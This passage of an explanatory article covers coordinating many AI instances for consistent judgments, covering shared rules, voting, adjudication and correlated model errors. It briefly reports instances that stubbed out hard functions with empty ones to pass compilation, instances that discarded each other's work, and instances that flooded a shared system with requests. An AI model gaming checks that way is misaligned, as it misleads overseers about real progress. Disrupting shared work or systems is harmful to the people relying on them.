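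| Orchestrator's system prompt | Only if the orchestrator repeats them | Only if the orchestrator repeats them | Yes |
| Main CLAUDE.md file | Yes, unless its definition leaves the file out | No | Yes |
| Definition of a custom type of worker | Yes, for workers of that type | No | No |
| Start-up option that adds text to every worker's system prompt | Yes | Yes | No |

The Explore type is easy to choose by mistake, because it can read files but not change them, which seems to suit reading 50 complaints. If the orchestrator uses Explore for some piles and a general-purpose worker for others, some workers will have the rules and some won't. The workers may also run on different models, because with some kinds of account Explore runs on Claude Opus when the main conversation runs on Claude Fable.

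Anthropic says it leaves the file out because the orchestrator still has the file when it reads the results, so most rules needn't reach the worker. This makes sense for a worker that looks for files. But an orchestrator that receives only "complaint 871: do not flag" can't apply the near-miss rule afterwards, because it hasn't seen the letter. If a worker must follow a rule, Anthropic advises the user to restate it in the request to delegate. The user should also tell the orchestrator to copy the rule word for word, because if it paraphrases, the workers will again receive twenty rewritten briefs.

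The start-up option is safer because no model handles the text, but it works only when a script runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Someone who calls a model directly can do the same with a script that joins the shared text, the local brief and the complaints.

These details apply to Claude Code in 2026 and change between versions. Other companies' tools may pass on more or less, so a user of Codex, for example, would need to check its current documentation.

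Testing delivery in the job itself is also worthwhile. The shared text could begin with a version number and a code that nobody would guess, such as "version 1, heron", followed by an instruction to copy both into the output. If worker 12 returns its verdicts without the code, a script can reject them and send the pile out again. The code shows that the text reached the worker, but not that the worker followed it.

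### What belongs in the shared text

An instruction belongs in the shared text if it could change how another instance decides a similar complaint. Other instructions can go in the brief for a single instance.

| Shared text | One worker's brief |
|---|---|
| Definitions, such as "normal use" | Which complaints to read |
| Formats, such as how to write dates and missing facts | Where to find them |
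| What to count, such as complaints or customers | Facts that matter only to this pile |
| The list of categories | |
| The default when no rule fits | |
| The version number | |

A fact that seems to concern only one worker's batch may matter to other workers too. Suppose worker 3 has many letters about one kettle, so the orchestrator adds to its brief that the company recalled this kettle in March. Worker 18 has a single letter about the same kettle, but its brief doesn't mention the recall. The recall belongs in the shared text, since it could affect both workers' verdicts. A note that complaints 120 to 131 are transcripts of phone calls, with possible spelling mistakes in the names, can stay in worker 3's brief.

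The orchestrator should also keep advice about emphasis out of the briefs. Even a mild instruction like "Look carefully at the kettles" may make one worker stricter than the other nineteen. Given Yan's experience with managers that give too many orders, it seems safest to let the orchestrator fill in only the complaint numbers, file locations and local facts on a fixed form.

### The rules behind the Bun port

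*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job in which many instances worked from the same written rules. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Over 11 days, he used up to 64 instances of Claude at a time to translate more than 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust.

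Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate recurring patterns in Bun's code. Claude recorded the results in a file called PORTING.md. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the file's length as 600 lines and quotes one of its ground rules, which bans several common Rust libraries because Bun has its own code for what they do.

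A second file, LIFETIMES.tsv, recorded decisions that the old code had left implicit. Zig programmers have to keep track of when the program can release each piece of memory, while Rust usually requires the code to make this explicit. Instances of Claude went through the data fields, proposed an answer for each one and had two other instances challenge it. More instances then searched both files for conflicting advice, and Sumner read the files himself.

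The instances tried the rules on three of the 1,448 files before they started on the rest. For each file, one instance translated, two checked the result against the original and the shared rules, and one made corrections. According to Anthropic's guide to such projects, one instance translated three files with the rules, another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third compared the two versions and wrote new rules from the differences. The trial exposed two serious problems before they could spread to the other files.

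The kettle company could make the same comparison by having one worker judge 50 complaints with the rules and another judge the same 50 without them. Repeating this a few times to allow for chance would show which rules change verdicts. A rule that makes no difference on several hundred complaints may only make the text longer.

Bun's existing tests all passed before Sumner adopted the new code, and Anthropic reports that 19 faults appeared later and that the team has fixed them. It's unclear how much of this success came from the shared rules, because nobody ported Bun without them for comparison. The project also had a compiler, which rejects code with certain kinds of mistakes, and a test suite with a million checks. Both would have caught many inconsistencies whatever the rules contained. The kettle company has no comparable way to detect a wrong verdict on a complaint.

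### When no rule fits

Suppose a customer boils milk in her kettle and it foams over, just missing her hand. The company's definition of normal use doesn't settle whether this counts.

If worker 7 guesses without reporting the gap, nobody will know about it, and the worker may apply its guess to the rest of its pile. If it stops to ask, the pile waits until somebody answers. For a job of this size, it's better to finish the pile and make the case easy to find. The shared text can tell workers to do three things:

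1. Apply the stated default, which in this job is to flag.
2. Mark the complaint "no rule fits".
3. Add the missing question in one sentence, such as "Is boiling milk normal use?"

The instructions for code ports in Anthropic's guide are similar. An instance that can't translate something confidently leaves a note explaining why, and another instance deals with it in a later step.

The workers' questions must also reach the company. In Claude Code, only a worker's final message returns to the orchestrator, so the output form needs a field for questions, which a script can then collect for the safety officer. The company shouldn't expect the workers to tell each other, because according to Yan, instances don't pass discoveries to their siblings through a manager by default. He lists this among the field's open problems.

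Workers can report only the gaps they notice. A worker that assumes milk doesn't belong in a kettle will leave the complaint unflagged and report nothing. A lack of questions therefore doesn't prove that the rules are complete. Giving every worker a few of the same complaints can reveal gaps that nobody reported.

### A new ruling in the middle of the job

Suppose ten workers have finished by the time the question about milk reaches the safety officer. She decides that boiling milk isn't normal use because the manual forbids it, and the shared text becomes version 2. The other ten workers start with the new version. If nobody revisits the finished piles, only the early ones will contain flagged milk accidents. If the orchestrator assigned the complaints by date, the problem will appear to have gone away in the report.

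To prevent this, every verdict should include the version number of the rules used to reach it. A script can then treat a complaint as finished only if its verdict has the current version number, or if someone has confirmed that the rule change doesn't affect that verdict. In Anthropic's guide, a script rebuilds the list of remaining work by checking which translated files exist. The company can do the same with verdicts by deleting the ones that need another reading.

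It then has to decide how much to rerun. Anthropic recommends changing the rule and redoing only the files it affects. In another project described in the same guide, Mike Krieger of Anthropic ported a program from Python to TypeScript, revised the rules after each attempt, and threw away the first two.

Redoing everything guarantees a single standard, but it takes more work and adds noise. If two runs under the new rules differ on 2% of complaints, rereading the 500 finished ones will change about ten verdicts for reasons unrelated to milk. Redoing only the affected complaints avoids most of this, provided the company can find them. If the form records what happened and which rule decided the verdict, a search for milk and for "normal use" should produce a short list. If the workers recorded only verdicts, someone has to reread all 500 letters.

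A selective rerun works best when each complaint has its own call. If worker 3 first read the milk complaint among 49 others, rereading it alone changes its context as well as the rule.

The switch to a new version should also happen at a planned time. Claude Code detects changes to a worker's definition within seconds and uses the new text for the next worker it starts. If somebody corrects a sentence while workers are running, those that start a minute later will follow a different rule, and the report may not show the difference. It's safer to save each version as a new file than to edit the old one.

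Some changes to the conventions can't wait. About two minutes after Sumner started the full translation, instances that shared one copy of the code began to interfere with each other. One set aside all unfinished changes, another brought them back, and then one discarded them. Sumner had Claude add a rule against the commands responsible and resumed the work. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, some instances replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Each time, one edit reached every later instance, whereas if the briefs had been written separately, somebody would have had to correct each one.

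### What shared instructions cost

Every worker has to read the whole shared text, including rules for cases not in its pile. With twenty workers, a 2,000-token text adds 40,000 tokens of reading to the about 200,000 in the complaints. If the shared text comes before the local brief, its identical wording can qualify for the caching discount, which twenty differently worded briefs would miss.

The greater worry is that a worker will overlook rules in a long text. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from Uber, where a system checks training data while people are still writing it. For a test, a model wrote 20 rules for composing a conversation. Eight concerned format (such as message length), five were simple (such as opening with a greeting), and seven were subjective (such as keeping a professional tone). Each test conversation broke exactly one rule.

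The researchers compared two ways of finding the violation. RE-AD checks each rule separately, using ordinary code for format rules, Gemini 3 Flash for simple rules and Gemini 3 Pro for subjective ones. The other method uses a single model to check all the rules at once. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | All rules | Format | Simple | Subjective | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at a time (RE-AD) | 0.749 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.551 | 2.3 s |
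| All at once, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.742 | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.612 | 36.9 s |
| All at once, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.628 | 0.471 | 0.890 | 0.590 | 5.8 s |

RE-AD and Gemini 3 Pro have almost equal overall scores. RE-AD's advantage comes entirely from the format rules, which it checks with code, while checking everything at once did slightly better on the rules that needed a model. Malreddy and colleagues suggest that a subjective rule can lose useful context when a model checks it separately from the other rules. Neither method was good at subjective rules, and about 60% of RE-AD's alarms on them were false.

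The test used one artificial set of rules, a model supplied the correct answers for the simple and subjective ones, and the results measured accuracy rather than agreement between runs. The test therefore doesn't show that splitting up rules makes workers more consistent, but it does support moving anything code can check, such as date formats and permitted values, out of the shared text. Rules that depend on each other should probably stay together. For example, a worker can't apply rule 6, which settles conflicts between the other rules, without seeing them.

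#### Conflicts and ignored rules

A local brief can contradict the shared text. If the orchestrator writes "concentrate on injuries", a worker may take this as permission to skip near misses. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) lists seven ways to give Claude instructions, which differ in authority and in whether they last through a long session. The company shouldn't rely on a worker to decide which instruction takes precedence, so the shared text can include the sentence, "If your brief conflicts with these rules, follow the rules and report the conflict."

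Workers may also understand a rule and still not follow it. Anthropic's guide requires reviewing instances to cite the rule behind each objection, so that a departure from the rules becomes a repair task. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the guide recommends adding a sentence to the rules and redoing the affected batch instead of correcting each file by hand.

Software can enforce some rules directly. Sumner found that asking instances not to overload the machine with heavy tests wasn't enough, so he set hard limits on memory and processor use. The machine still crashed several times. The kettle company's rule is easier to enforce. If a worker records an injury but answers "do not flag", a script can detect the contradiction and return the complaint.

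#### Testing the delivery

Neither Sumner's account nor the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues compares one shared text with rules that an orchestrator rewrites for each worker, but the company can run that comparison on its own complaints. Ten workers would receive the shared text word for word, and ten would receive briefs the orchestrator wrote from it. All twenty would read the same 50 complaints in the same order. The company could then compare the two groups' flip rates and how often each group matches the safety officer's verdicts. Another ten workers could get the shared text with the near-miss rule repeated just before the complaints, to see whether repetition helps.

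The test could easily miss a small problem. If the orchestrator gets each rule right 98% of the time, all ten rewritten briefs will state the near-miss rule correctly in about 82% of tests, and the flip rates will show no difference on that rule. Reading the briefs takes less effort. Twenty briefs with six rules each contain 120 statements, which a person can compare with the original in perhaps an hour. The share of statements that changed a rule's meaning can then replace the assumed 2% error rate.

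## Settling disputed cases and checking for shared mistakes

Even good shared instructions leave some cases in dispute. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models from different companies sort 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. When the models made up their own themes, all four assigned the same theme to only 1.4% of the comments. When they chose from 17 categories that experts had written for these comments, all four agreed on 29.9%. That is a large improvement, but it leaves 70% of the comments without an agreed category.

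The kettle company can settle disputes that its rules leave open by holding a vote, appointing one instance as adjudicator, letting the workers see each other's answers, or asking a person.

### What a vote can steady

In a majority vote, several instances judge the same complaint and the most common verdict wins. If each instance independently flags the complaint with probability $p$, a majority of three flags it with probability

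$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that all three flag it, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Two such votes give different results with probability $2P(1-P)$, by the same formula as for two single runs.

| Probability of a flag | One run | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
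| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At $p = 0.9$, three votes cut the chance that two repeated decisions differ from 0.18 to 0.05. At $p = 0.6$, they cut it only from 0.48 to 0.46, and the company would need about 90 votes per complaint to reach 0.05.

Suppose the company held a three-way vote on all 1,000 complaints, with the usual mix of 900 clear and 100 borderline ones. The number of verdicts that change between two runs of the job would fall from 66 to 46, at three times the cost. About 17 of the 20 avoided changes would be on clear complaints, so close cases would still need a ruling or a person to decide them.

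Voting also makes the model's most common verdict on each complaint even more common. If a complaint deserves a flag but an instance flags it only 10% of the time, a majority of three will flag it 3% of the time. Like a temperature of zero, a vote can therefore make similar customers' verdicts differ more often. When workers 3 and 18 flagged the two kettle complaints with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the customers got different verdicts in 74% of runs. Taking a three-way vote on each worker's pile raises that to 87%. When workers read piles, it's better to put the three readings of a complaint in three different piles, so that a pile that is read leniently affects only one vote.

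The gain in accuracy from taking the most common of several answers from the same model can be small. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026), models recorded the features of rituals described in 567 texts. Using the most common of ten answers typically raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02.

### Sending only the disputes further

Most complaints don't need a vote, so the company can save calls by repeating only the disputed ones. The following procedure gives every complaint its own call and uses the original brief, under which 100 complaints are borderline. Better rules would reduce the numbers in steps 2 to 4.

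1. Two instances judge each complaint, which takes 2,000 calls. They disagree on about 66 complaints, 48 of them borderline and 18 clear.
2. Three new instances judge each of the 66, which takes 198 calls. If all three agree, their verdict stands. This settles about 31 complaints, including nearly all the clear ones.
3. The safety officer decides the other 35 and turns recurring questions into rules.
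4. A script searches the workers' forms for every complaint that a new rule affects, including those on which the first two instances agreed. Two instances then judge each of these again. If 60 complaints depend on whether near misses count, this takes 120 calls.

The total is 2,318 calls and 35 letters for the safety officer, compared with 3,000 calls for a three-way vote on everything.

Step 4 matters because the first two instances will agree by luck on about 52 of the 100 borderline complaints. Suppose the safety officer would flag all 100. A single run leaves 40 unflagged, a three-way vote on every complaint leaves 35, and steps 1 to 3 leave 19. About 11 of those 19 depend on near misses, so step 4 would find them.

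A panel of different models can also be used to choose which cases to escalate. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats the share of models that agree on an answer as a measure of confidence, which a system can use to decide when not to answer.

### One adjudicator

Step 2 could instead use an *adjudicator*, a single instance that reads the disputed letter and both workers' reasons, and decides. This takes 66 calls instead of 198. An adjudicator can also weigh reasons, which a vote can't. If one worker quotes a mention of a burn in the fourth paragraph that the other missed, the adjudicator can check the quote against the letter.

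When both workers read the letter correctly but differ over what "serious" means, another instance of the same model has no better basis for deciding than they did. If it judges each dispute in a separate call, its verdicts on borderline complaints will probably vary as much as any other single run's. If it reads all 66 disputes in one context, it may apply a more consistent standard, but a single interpretation of "serious" could then decide all 48 borderline disputes, and the next run could use a different interpretation.

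An adjudicator is more useful when instances are searching for problems than when they are judging a fixed list. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 instances that searched 15 open-source programs for security faults. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate instance ruled on whether each reported fault was real and new. Judging whether a fault is new requires seeing all the reports, so a vote among reviewers who each see only one wouldn't work.

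A vote among searches could also discard real faults. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 faults. Separate instances, each directed to particular parts of the code, found 21 faults, nine of which the group had missed, using about a quarter as many tokens. Checking a fault that only one instance reports makes more sense than outvoting it. Anthropic didn't compare its adjudicator with a vote, so the experiment can't show which is more accurate.

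### Showing instances each other's answers

Workers might settle a dispute themselves if they could see each other's verdicts. A May 2026 study by Najera and colleagues tested a version of this on 40 of the public comments. The four models had agreed on ten of these comments, split between two categories on ten, split more widely on ten, and differed on ten over whether the writer supported the rule.

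In the first round, the four models and one human annotator each gave every comment a label in their own words, without seeing anyone else's. In the second round, each model saw all four models' labels and could keep its own, adopt another or write a new one. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds, but the models never saw the annotator's.

| | Kept its own framing | Adopted another's | Wrote a new one |
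|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

Seeing the other answers didn't reliably produce agreement. For example, one short comment supported the rule because it would help "food deserts", areas where fresh food is hard to buy. Its labels fell into two framings in the first round and four in the second.

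The models and the annotator each found framings that the other had missed. A convenience-store worker objected that food would spoil if shops had to display a minimum number of items, and the annotator first labeled this a restriction on the shops' ability to operate. After seeing the models' labels, the annotator changed the label to "unworkable requirements" and credited one of the models' labels. For a letter from rural Wisconsin, the annotator chose food insecurity in both rounds because it covers more than access to food, while all the models chose labels about access or nutrition.

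The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the changes matched a framing that a model had used in the first round, and the other nine did not. Najera and colleagues describe the nine as absent from the models' output, but the annotator had also seen the models' second-round labels, which may have suggested some of those changes.

The counts are also rough because they depend on which wordings the researchers treated as the same framing. Llama had 20 new framings before the researchers merged some groups by hand, and 12 afterward. The models ran at temperature 1, and no model answered a second time without seeing the others' labels, so some of the changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation. The study had only one annotator and didn't measure whether the revised labels were better.

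#### Sharing facts instead of verdicts

Discussion can fail even when the group has all the evidence it needs. Anthropic gave groups of four instances of the same model a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each instance also had facts of its own that together favoured the better one. After discussing the choice and voting, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single instance that received all the facts was right almost every time.

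The instances often failed to share information that only they had, or gave it too little weight once the others seemed to agree. Making them trust each other more wouldn't be a safe fix. In another of Anthropic's tests, an instance relied on four sources, one of which gave false reports. As the false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its decisions right, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

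For the complaints, giving one adjudicator the letter and all the recorded facts seems better than letting the workers discuss their verdicts. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, supports a similar approach. Under it, Claude should treat what comes back from a group of workers it runs as information to assess, not as instructions.

### Unanimous and wrong

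Suppose a customer writes that her fridge stopped cooling overnight and she threw away the milk. Under rule 3, workers don't flag a product that simply stops working, so all twenty leave the letter unflagged in every run. None of them marks it "no rule fits", because rule 3 fits. But the safety officer wrote that rule with toasters in mind, and she might well want to hear about fridges, since another customer may drink the spoiled milk. The flip rate for this complaint is zero, and the workers would also agree perfectly if it were repeated in every pile.

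Copies of one model can also make the same mistake when no misleading rule causes it. Anthropic found that copies in similar situations often make the same choice even when they have countless options. Of 30 instances that began building a game at the same time, 18 named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several instances in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

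Identical choices did more damage when the instances shared a computer system with limited capacity. The instances repeatedly sent requests to get their jobs accepted, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. One instance doing this would have been a nuisance, but the group overwhelmed the system.

More votes from the same model don't correct a shared mistake. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of individual people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and Llama did so for 84 to 90%. For the group that the models represented worst, combining five runs led to about as many errors as using one.

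*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that check the steps of mathematical solutions. With voting, one model's score on altered problems fell from 76% to 32%. Something else probably changed too, because if single runs are right 76% of the time on average, a vote over many runs has to be right on at least 52% of the problems. Even so, voting generally removes occasional errors and makes consistent ones look more certain.

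High agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when there are many possible wrong answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if a model's errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, any answer it gives more than a third of the time must be right. If all its errors fall on a single wrong answer, no level of agreement proves that an answer is right. A decision to flag or not has only one wrong answer, so by this reasoning even a 20 to 0 vote can't prove the verdict right.

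### Different models, same mistakes

A model from another company may not offer an independent opinion, even though its weights are different. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so about 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

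The same study simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable rather than wrongly rejected. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance of an interview elsewhere than if the employers' rankings were independent.

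Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, which independent judges would hardly ever be. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority was right on 72.0% of all the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

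"Right" here means that a model agreed with the majority of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority opinions. But clearer questions show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

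Newer models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by Kohli's formula the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models, errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

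Some groups of models err together less than this. Goodall and colleagues' seven models, two of them very small, agreed with each other much less than two people did (an average kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.57). The company therefore can't assume that a second model will share the first one's mistakes, or that it won't.

### Checking the verdicts nobody disputes

The company has to look for shared mistakes among the verdicts its workers agree on. People are the most useful check because their errors differ more from one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

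#### A reference set

Before the job, the safety officer can decide the correct verdicts on, say, 100 complaints, then compare the workers' verdicts with hers. She should judge each complaint by whether she would want to know about it, without consulting the rules. If she applies rule 3 to the fridge, her verdict will repeat the rule's mistake, and workers who make the same mistake will be marked correct. She should also leave out the examples in the shared text, since workers could copy those verdicts.

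Even after a perfect score on 100 complaints, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. The set should include plenty of serious complaints, or workers could do well on it by flagging almost nothing.

Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small set of trusted answers, which they used to choose between a plain majority vote and more complex ways of combining verdicts. Their method selected the majority vote on all eight collections of factual claims. The company would probably gain more from extra reference verdicts than from a more complex voting method.

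#### A blind sample of unanimous verdicts

A person should also read some of the complaints on which every worker agreed, without seeing the verdicts. Najera and colleagues' annotator changed more than half of the labels after seeing the models' answers, so a reviewer who sees "do not flag" first may be less likely to object.

Random samples often miss rare mistakes. Suppose all the workers leave the same 900 complaints unflagged, but nine of them should have been flagged. A random sample of 100 has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the nine, and a sample of 300 has a 97% chance. Adding unflagged complaints that look risky, such as those containing "burn", "sparks" or "ill", helps. The random sample is still necessary to find dangers that nobody thought to search for.

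#### A second model family

A second model costs less than a person, but the company's choice of model matters. For a rough calculation from Hossain and colleagues' results, suppose the main model makes 1,000 judgments and gets 80 wrong. A second leading model with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the main model's, would disagree with about 32 of the 80 wrong judgments. It would also wrongly dispute about 32 correct ones.

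The smaller open models in their study were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. One of them would dispute about 44 of the 80 errors, along with about 300 correct verdicts. A person would have to read nearly 350 disputed cases to find those 44 errors, compared with about 65 cases to find 32 with the stronger model.

With either model, a dispute is a reason to look at the complaint, and the second model's agreement is only weak evidence that the first was right. In some of these tests, the company should also give the second model the letters without the rules, because if both models apply rule 3, both will overlook the fridge.

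#### A test of the convention itself

To check the rules separately from the workers, the company can take 50 letters about a wide range of products. The safety officer marks the ones she would want to see, again without using the rules. A colleague then applies the rules to the same letters exactly as written. Where their choices differ, the rules give a result she doesn't want, even if the workers follow them perfectly.

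The company can also check its verdicts against later events. If a product injures a customer, the company can look up earlier complaints about the same fault and see which rule kept them from being flagged. This check comes too late to prevent the injury, but it can catch a mistake that the safety officer shares with the models.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Some disputes have no correct answer. Najera and colleagues argue that one public comment can reasonably support several themes, and that disagreement between models helps show which comments do. In their study, the experts' list of categories reduced the share of comments with three or four competing themes from 78.3% to 12.4%. They think the list mostly hid these differences instead of resolving them, because the comments still made several arguments but each model had to choose one category.

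They therefore want agencies to keep every reading with the name of the model that produced it, and to let a human reviewer decide how to organise them. The usual accuracy scores wouldn't reveal the problem. When the models made up their own themes, each was 92 to 97% accurate at judging whether a comment supported the rule, yet they organised the arguments very differently. An official who saw only one model's summary couldn't know that another had found different arguments in the same comments.

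Part of the disagreement comes from asking for a single label. The convenience-store worker wrote about both the requirements and the food that would spoil, so a form that allowed two themes could record both. The kettle company can likewise allow two labels for a letter about a late parcel and a broken handle.

This doesn't work for the flag, because the safety team either phones a customer or doesn't, and two customers with the same broken handle should be treated the same. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules for Claude, but its constitution says rules make more sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. A safety flag seems to be such a case, even if reasonable people would set different thresholds for it.

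The company can still record the disagreement behind a uniform decision. The entry for complaint 112 might read "flagged, 3 to 2, dispute over near misses", with the workers' reasons attached. The safety team acts on the flag, and the safety officer has the arguments for both sides if she reconsiders the rule.
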